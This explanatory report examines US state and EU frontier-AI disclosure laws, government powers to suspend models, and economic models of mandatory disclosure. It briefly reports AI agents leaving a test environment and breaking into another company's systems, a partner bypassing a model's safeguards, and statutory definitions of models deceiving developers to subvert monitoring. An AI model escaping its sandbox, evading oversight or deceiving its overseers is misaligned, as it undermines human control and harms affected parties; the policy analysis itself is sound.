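# Whether mandatory disclosure of frontier AI risks has force when no authority can block deployment

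## What do the disclosure laws require, and what would it mean for them to have force?

Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI risk requires the companies building the most capable AI models to publish information about catastrophic risk or give it to a public authority. California enacted the first American law of this kind in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, and the European Union's AI Act includes comparable reporting duties as part of a much broader law. Under the three state laws, a developer may publish its risk assessment and release its model on the same day, and no official has to approve either. These laws don't create a power to block, meaning legal authority to refuse, suspend or withdraw a model's release or use. People disagree about whether a disclosure duty can change what a developer does without such a power.

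California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how the March 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, brought a rather different law into line with California's. The third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, began as SB 315. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the rest later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

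The California, New York and Illinois texts share whole paragraphs word for word. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes them as an apparently coordinated set, in which California provides for transparency, New York for an oversight office, and Illinois for an audit.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

All three states define a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls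 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models.

The law uses computing power as a stand-in for capability, and the California Legislature evidently expected that measure to become outdated. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

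"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these statutes. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
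- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The laws do not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage, and they exclude harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. Because the threshold applies to a single incident, a model that injured a few people in each of a thousand unconnected events would not meet it. These laws therefore do not cover most of what people complain about in AI products, from bias to bad medical advice.

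### Why legislators chose disclosure

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set up a regulatory framework meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that report's recommendations, and as much narrower than SB 1047.

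In the statute's opening findings, the California Legislature concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised because the major developers had begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It also wanted public authorities to learn of serious incidents promptly, and to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that the act aims at openness, and that everyone's safety will also depend on whether developers build and release their models with "due care". New York's legislators repeated most of these findings but narrowed the one on incident reports, writing that the reports let the government "monitor effectively", where California's legislators had written "monitor, assess, and respond effectively".

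Supporters present disclosure as a middle course. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, said at its signing that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards rather than a ban or inaction, the Daily Herald reported. Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

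### The five duties

The safety framework is the document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The developer must write it, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The California Legislature listed ten subjects for it to cover. They include:

- how the developer sets the capability thresholds at which it treats a model as potentially catastrophic, and which safeguards it then applies;
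- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it secures unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- how it manages internal deployment, that is, its own use of a model inside the company.

No provision specifies where a developer must set a threshold or how strong a safeguard must be. New York's wording is a little more demanding, since it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

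Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The basic report has seven items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and includes little about danger. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card or model card, the technical document that many developers already issue with a model, satisfies the duty if it contains these items. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties for use, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, however capable it is.

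Incident reports go to the state. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, for which the statutes give a closed list:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

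Theft of a frontier model's weights is not by itself a reportable incident. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and that period can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for a long internal inquiry. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

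Large frontier developers must report separately on internal deployment by sending the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer may set the alternative schedule itself and notify the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to it. Because the duty covers "any assessment", it does not itself require developers to carry one out, although their frameworks must explain how they assess this risk.

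The fifth duty prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also prohibited from misleading about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. On its face, the wording also covers blog posts and interviews, because it is not limited to the required documents.

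The EU's AI Act, by contrast, primarily regulates conduct. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It also requires them to report, mostly to the authorities rather than to the public.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they disclose | To whom | By when | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; transparency report; incidents; summaries of internal-deployment risk | The public (framework, transparency report); Office of Emergency Services (the rest) | Transparency report by release; incidents in 15 days; summaries every three months by default | Attorney general |
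| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incidents in 72 hours; ownership statement every two years | Attorney general; the office, for the ownership statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus an independent audit | The public; the state emergency agency; the attorney general | As in New York, but ownership statement every year; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney general; the agency, for the ownership statement |
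| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Technical documentation; serious incidents and corrective measures; a summary of training content | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities; the public (training summary only) | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold; incidents without undue delay; documentation on request | European Commission |

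Illinois delays its framework requirement but not its transparency report, so during 2027 a large developer must apparently summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require. California's law already requires such a framework, so the gap should make little practical difference.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

Developers may redact a safety framework or transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

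Incident reports and internal-deployment summaries are confidential from the start. The California Legislature exempted both from the state's Public Records Act, which lets the public demand government documents, because it judged that release might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The public instead gets a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, due from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

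Agencies that receive confidential filings may share some of them with other parts of government. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The clause that permits this does not mention the internal-deployment summaries, and the act lets only staff with a specific need to know see them. The New York State Senate's text allows wider sharing. The new office may share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the act.

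Customers, investors and journalists can put pressure on a developer over its published framework, but not over a quarterly summary they will never read. For models the company has not yet released, that summary may be the only document the law requires that covers the risks of their current use. Any effect the summary has must come through officials or from the discipline of having to write it.

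### Three senses of force

A disclosure duty can have force in three ways: developers may comply with it, it may change their conduct, or it may provide a remedy. A law may achieve one of these without another.

A disclosure law has force in the sense of compliance when developers publish and file the required documents on time and truthfully. Anyone can check whether a public transparency report appeared by the release date and contains the required items, but it is harder to check from outside whether the report is true. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given company made its confidential filings.

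Force as conduct means that developers behave more safely because of the duty. For example, they might run a test they would have skipped, delay a release, or tighten control over a model in internal deployment. It is hard to show that the duty caused such a change. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that the major companies already claim to follow, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 is good evidence of compliance but poor evidence of changed conduct. Still, if a company had announced a practice and neglected it, a legal duty to follow its own framework could change its behaviour without any change to the document. Convincing evidence would be a change that came after the duty and that other pressures, such as customers or bad publicity, do not explain as well.

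A disclosure law has force as remedy if someone can obtain a penalty, an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop), or compensation from a court or an agency when a developer fails in its duty. Under the three state acts, this is chiefly the attorney general, who can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Only large frontier developers face these penalties, so a smaller developer that ignores its duty to report an incident breaks the law without facing them. The New York and Illinois acts state expressly that they give private persons no right to sue. All three acts leave rights and remedies under other laws intact, so a remedy may come from another law.

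Suppose a large developer's framework promises a bioweapons test before every release, and the company releases a model without one. The company has violated the statute, which requires it to follow its own framework. If the attorney general finds out and wins a penalty, the law has force as remedy, although the untested model has been in use all along. Whether the law also has force as conduct depends on whether the company runs the test before its next release or instead removes the promise from its framework and publishes a justification within 30 days.

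## Is it true that no authority can stop a frontier model?

The claim that no authority can stop a frontier model is false in general. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its newest model, Claude Fable 5, offline for everyone for about 18 days. The European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the EU market, and Chinese regulators review public AI services before launch. The claim is true of the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, which do not let any official refuse or suspend a release. Legislators in California and New York had first passed bills that went further.

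### How California and New York dropped their bans

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that September, would have banned developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers also could not have used such a model themselves, except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would initially have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with some models fine-tuned from them.

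The bill would have let a developer assess its own model and release it without a license or anyone's approval. The developer would then have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model, but not individual releases. The courts would have had the power to block a model. An attorney general who believed that a developer had broken the ban could have sued for an injunction as well as damages. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols.

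Legislators also wanted to require that, before training began, a developer be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. The developer's protocol had to describe when it would do so. Companies operating large computing clusters needed a similar ability to shut down their customers' workloads. The companies kept control of the shutdown capability, which did not extend to copies of the weights that someone else controlled.

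Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the July 2026 Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. He may be right about the bill's reporting duty, which covered some cases of a model acting without a user's request. It is harder to argue that the bill's ban would have applied, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and the ban exempted reasonable evaluation. The attorney general would first have had to persuade a court that the test was unreasonable.

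New York's ban got further because Governor Hochul signed it. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the original wording barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 53 has no equivalent. The original New York definition of "deploy", unlike California's, also covered a developer's own use of a model, except for training, development and evaluation.

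DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) identified a second substantive duty in the text Hochul signed in December 2025, to put appropriate safeguards in place against unreasonable risk. It also reported that she and the legislature had apparently already agreed to remove the ban, which they did on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment also replaced the old safety protocol with a California-style framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is now $1 million, where the original text allowed $10 million, and the cap on later ones fell from $30 million to $3 million.

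New York's one remaining prohibition bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current statement of its ownership and contacts and paid a fee towards the regulator's costs. This is a condition of doing business in the state and does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

### What SB 53 lets the attorney general ask for

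Under SB 53, California's attorney general can ask a court only for a civil penalty, whose size depends on how severe the violation was. According to the enacted text, as copied in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer can incur the penalty by breaching any of five duties, none of which depends on whether the model is too dangerous to release. A developer that sets a very high threshold for concern, publishes it, follows it and reports truthfully has therefore complied with SB 53, whatever its model can do.

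The act does provide for injunctions, but only for whistleblowers. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can ask a court for a temporary order against the developer if they face retaliation for reporting a danger or a violation. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The legislature therefore considered injunctions when it wrote the act, but it did not give the attorney general the power to seek them to enforce the disclosure duties.

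A developer could argue that this omission was deliberate. But the act leaves remedies under other laws intact, so an attorney general can still ask a court to restrain a developer under another statute. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far other statutes allow this.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

California has additional authority over OpenAI under charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the state's attorney general supervises charitable assets. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the nonprofit. Attorney General Rob Bonta did not oppose the change, and OpenAI accepted conditions in a memorandum of understanding with him.

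Under the memorandum, the nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee with authority to require safeguards, including halting a model's release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI has thus promised Bonta that a committee of its own nonprofit's directors will be able to stop its releases, but the memorandum does not let him order a halt himself. The state gains a commitment that OpenAI would break if it quietly abolished the committee or took away its authority. The committee could still approve a release that Bonta considered reckless. The agreement binds only OpenAI, not Anthropic, Google or Meta.

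### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government has no law that licenses frontier models, but it has stopped one. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two closely related models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected users. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

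The department acted through an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, officials can privately tell a single company, with immediate effect and without first consulting the public, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein, a law professor, described the June order as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

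The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter after Bloomberg published it. Officials cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

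Even if the models count as controlled technology, the department has to show that using one is an export. When the user is a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations count it as an export only if technology or source code is "released" to them. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access within export controls, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

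One reply is that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, so access gradually gives the technology away. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the regulations do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code as a release, even though a skilled person can reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein offers a better reply. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes a model's answers if they help someone build a cyberweapon. But that argument applies only to particular dangerous answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

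David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. In Sacks's account, the government learned of the problem from the partner's demonstration. Neither side mentioned a filing under a disclosure law.

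The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A customer, Legion Legaltech, had challenged the order in court a week earlier.

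In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The company also said it would give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. By blocking a model, the government therefore obtained disclosure, among other commitments, on terms that no legislature had set and with a threat that SB 53 lacks.

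Export control is still an awkward way to make models safe. The order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model was to people in the United States. Rozenshtein also criticised the letter for containing no standard, and argued that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should define when and how it may do so.

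Officials can also influence a release by asking. In June President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not think the process was optimal. By then OpenAI knew that Anthropic had reportedly refused a request and then received an order.

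### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to block a general-purpose model. The Commission can request that the provider take steps to comply with its legal duties, take steps to reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is up to €600 million.

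The Commission would normally begin by demanding documents. If those are not enough, it can require access to the model and evaluate it. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. Oddly, the clause on restriction and withdrawal does not repeat this condition, even though withdrawal is the most drastic measure. The only test there is the general one, that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A provider facing withdrawal would surely dispute what that test requires.

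These powers apply to models already on the market. A provider has to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, but it doesn't need permission to release the model. The Commission has held its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, which is too short a time for a settled practice to develop. Developers therefore can't yet tell how much evidence it would want before withdrawing a major model.

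### China's registration rule

China comes closest to requiring approval in advance. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Registration is officially a filing, not a licence, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices review large models before their public launch, and a provider whose registration they don't accept cannot lawfully offer the service. The authorities can also order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

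This power is stronger than anything in SB 1047, but it has a different purpose. Much of the assessment concerns the content a service might generate, including on political subjects, and only part of the assessment overlaps with catastrophic risk as the American statutes define it. The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a highly capable model and use it internally without registering it under them.

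### A scale from approval to penalties

The table below ranks the powers roughly from strongest to weakest. OpenAI's agreement with California does not fit this ranking because a committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit holds the power to halt a release.

| Power | Where it exists | What it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | China | Public generative AI services | Does not cover internal use; much of the review concerns content |
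| Suspension or withdrawal by an agency | European Union | General-purpose models on the EU market | Applies only after release; little practice so far |
| Suspension by an agency | United States (Commerce Department) | Access by foreign nationals | Doubtful legal basis; no published standard |
| Court order | California, through statutes other than SB 53 | Depends on the other statute | The attorney general must prove a violation of that statute |
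| Money penalties alone | California, New York and Illinois, under their disclosure acts | Failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow a framework | A dangerous model is not itself a violation |

SB 1047 would have put California on the fourth row by its own terms, with a ban that a court could enforce.

Strong powers also seem to be uncommon elsewhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information to assess how well prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks at the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for "risk mitigation, permission constraints, and deployment control capacity". That indicator covers more than the legal power to block deployment, so it does not show how many of the 24 governments could stop a model.

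All of these powers are weakest over internal deployment. China's registration rule exempts it, and the Commission's powers to restrict and withdraw are designed for models on the market. The Commerce Department's order applied inside Anthropic, but only to its foreign employees. The bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have applied to a developer's own use of a dangerous model, except for training and evaluation.

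## How could disclosure change a developer's conduct if nobody can forbid it?

A disclosure duty can change a developer's conduct if the people who read the disclosure can make the developer better or worse off. They don't need the power to forbid anything. A customer can buy from someone else, an engineer can resign, and a legislator can write a stricter law. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied eight American disclosure systems, including nutrition labels and corporate financial reports, and described how such laws work as an "action cycle" with six parts:

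1. A law requires disclosure.
2. New information appears.
3. Users take it in and weigh it.
4. Users act on it.
5. The company notices and works out what their actions mean for its own goals.
6. The company changes what it does.

Suppose SB 53 leads a developer to publish, with a new model, that its bioweapons filter failed one test in twenty. A drug company's purchasing team reads this, understands it and signs with a rival. The developer's sales staff learn why they lost the contract, and the managers pay for a better filter. This process could fail at several points. The purchasing team might never open the document, or might care only about price. The developer might also misread why it lost the sale. Fung and colleagues give the example of a cereal maker that may blame a rival's advertising when shoppers actually want healthier food.

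A law can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Shoppers who used nutrition labels to choose biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat did not lower their risk of heart disease. Similarly, some customers might use a transparency report to find the model with the loosest safeguards.

Readers mostly ignore information that takes effort to use. To influence them, it has to matter to their goals, reach them while they are deciding, and make sense to them. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions for a diner. A system card probably meets them only for a few specialists, and other readers depend on journalists, researchers and rating groups to turn it into something usable.

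Companies sometimes change their conduct before the public reads their disclosures. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. A frontier developer that expects an embarrassing result in its transparency report could fix the problem first or delay the release. This early effect matters a great deal under the American laws, because the report may appear on release day, too late for most readers to influence that release. But it depends on managers expecting somebody to react.

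### Who might react

Business customers are better able than individuals to use a safety framework, because many have staff who vet suppliers. They will look mainly for risks to themselves, such as leaked data or a loss of service like the Fable 5 suspension. Customers also need other suppliers they can switch to. Workplace labels on hazardous substances had little impact in the United States, according to Fung and colleagues, partly because workers could not easily change jobs or working conditions. A company that has built its product on one frontier model, and sees few comparable suppliers, has similar difficulty switching.

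Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005) explain in *From Food to Finance* that brokers, analysts and fund managers turn companies' financial reports into advice and trades for investors, and that companies closely watch how their share price responds. A safety disclosure would interest these professionals if it pointed to a fine, a lawsuit or a delayed product. A developer without listed shares has no daily share price to watch, but its backers can still ask about a troubling test before they invest more money.

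An insurer that reads a developer's disclosures could charge more, require a particular test or refuse cover. It has reason to read them only if its policy would make it pay for the harm, so a policy that excludes catastrophic AI losses removes that reason.

Employees can compare the published framework with what the company does, which outsiders rarely can. An engineer who objects to a rushed release can also cite the framework, which carries more weight than a private opinion. The company has reason to listen, because skilled researchers are expensive to replace. SB 53 also protects some employees from retaliation if they report a danger.

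Rival developers probably understand the disclosed documents best, and may respond by adopting a competitor's stricter test or advertising their own better results. But a developer that learns its competitors test less than it does may cut back on its own testing.

Prosecutors can compare what a company published with what it did, and sue over a false statement or a broken promise. Legislators can use disclosures to decide whether they need a stronger law. Fung and colleagues recount that after early figures from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 suggested discrimination in American lending, Congress let regulators consider those figures when banks asked permission to merge. The disclosures then mattered more to banks, because an authority could refuse something else they wanted.

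Most of these audiences will never see developers' confidential filings to the state. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for assessments that developers host. Developers may be more willing to take part if the findings stay private, but they then face no public pressure to deal with serious concerns.

### Why silence can look like bad news

If readers reward safe developers, safe developers should want to publish even if no law requires it. Economists call the strong version of this argument unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that the firm with the best news discloses it, so readers infer that every silent firm has something worse. The firm with the second-best news then discloses to escape that inference, and so on.

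Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each developer has the average score, 0.5, so everyone above 0.5 gains by publishing. The developers who stay silent then average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes too, then everyone above 0.125. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers take silence to mean the worst possible score.

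Voluntary reporting was patchy enough that California made it mandatory. A disclosure law would add little if readers' suspicion of silence were enough to make developers disclose, but this effect, known as unravelling, depends on conditions that frontier AI meets poorly.

Readers must be able to verify what a developer publishes. If a developer that scores 0.2 can claim 0.9, readers will discount every claim, and a developer that really scores 0.9 will gain little by saying so. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) explicitly assumed that announcements can be verified, and acknowledged that many other studies assume they cannot be unless a company backs them with a costly signal. Outsiders often cannot repeat a frontier developer's tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% for replication by third parties,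 because the framework committed the developer to publishing key evaluation materials but did not require any outsider to reproduce the results.

For disclosure to change their conduct, developers must also know which results their readers will welcome. A high score on a hacking test may alarm legislators but attract customers who defend computer networks. A developer that has to please both may prefer to publish nothing.

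### When silence may mean that nobody tested

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives two theories of why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. One, now a standard reply to the unravelling argument, is that readers may not know whether a manager has any information, so a company withholding bad news can look like one with no news.

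Now change the example so that a share *q* of developers has no test result and cannot prove that it has none. Tested developers publish scores above some cut-off *c* and withhold scores below it. The silent group then contains two kinds of developer:

- the untested, who make up a share *q* of all developers and whose models have an average safety of 1/2;
- the concealers, who make up a share (1 − *q*)*c* and have an average score of *c*/2.

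A developer that scores exactly *c* must do equally well by publishing or staying silent. The cut-off therefore has to equal the average safety of the silent group:

*c* = [*q* × 1/2 + (1 − *q*)*c* × *c*/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*c*² + 2*qc* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is *c* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

If *q* is 0.25, the cut-off is 0.5/1.5, or one third. A quarter of all developers have no result, and another quarter have a result below one third and withhold it. Readers rate the models of everyone in this silent half at one third. That is too low for the untested developers, whose models average one half, and too high for the concealers, whose models average one sixth.

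| Developers with no result (*q*) | Tested developers stay silent below | Silent developers, as a share of all | Concealers, as a share of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | None |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

Unravelling stops short of full disclosure even when almost every developer has a result. If one developer in a hundred has none, those with scores in the bottom 9% of the range can still hide their results. Since there are only a few frontier developers, it is more natural to treat *q* as how likely readers think it is that a given developer never ran the test. That probability may be quite high for a new kind of danger, where nobody has settled which tests a careful developer should run.

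### What a legal duty can repair

A duty to publish results stops developers that conceal results from passing as developers that have none, provided that someone can find out whether a result exists. In the example, the concealers would have to publish, and readers would know that the developers still silent had no result. A ban on misleading statements makes the published results more believable. SB 53 imposes both on large developers.

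Untested developers gain from such a duty, though. Readers rated them at one third when silence was suspicious, but now rate them at one half because silence only means that there is no result.

A duty to publish test results weakens a developer's reason to test. Suppose that testing costs money and that a developer's reward equals the score readers assign to it. If the developer may hide bad results, its expected reward is one third without a test and five ninths with one, because it can publish any score above one third and otherwise still receive one third. If it must publish its results, its expected reward is one half whether it tests or not, so it has no reason to pay for a test.

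Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a similar effect in a fuller model, where firms decide whether to pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Under mandatory disclosure, firms still have some reason to test, since knowing the risk lets them set a more profitable price, but they learn less than they would if they could withhold bad news. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of revealing known risks exceeds the loss from risks that nobody discovers.

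Less testing is not always a loss. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information, and he favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers. But his analysis concerns what a thing is worth to the buyer and seller, whereas testing an AI model for bioweapons risks mostly protects other people.

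The obvious remedy is to require testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would not discourage testing if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but actual testing rules are much cruder. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Prescribing tests for frontier AI would be harder still because the models change so quickly. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to developers.

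Heavier penalties also do not always bring out more information. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models sellers who must compensate buyers if someone later discovers that they withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Higher damages led to less disclosure over a wide range of conditions. The prospect of compensation makes buyers willing to pay more for an asset when the seller has disclosed nothing, so silence becomes more attractive to sellers. This result applies poorly to SB 53's civil penalties, which do not compensate customers. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) found that the risk of a lawsuit over hidden bad news leads firms to disclose less good news, but that stricter law may still be an efficient way to get information out.

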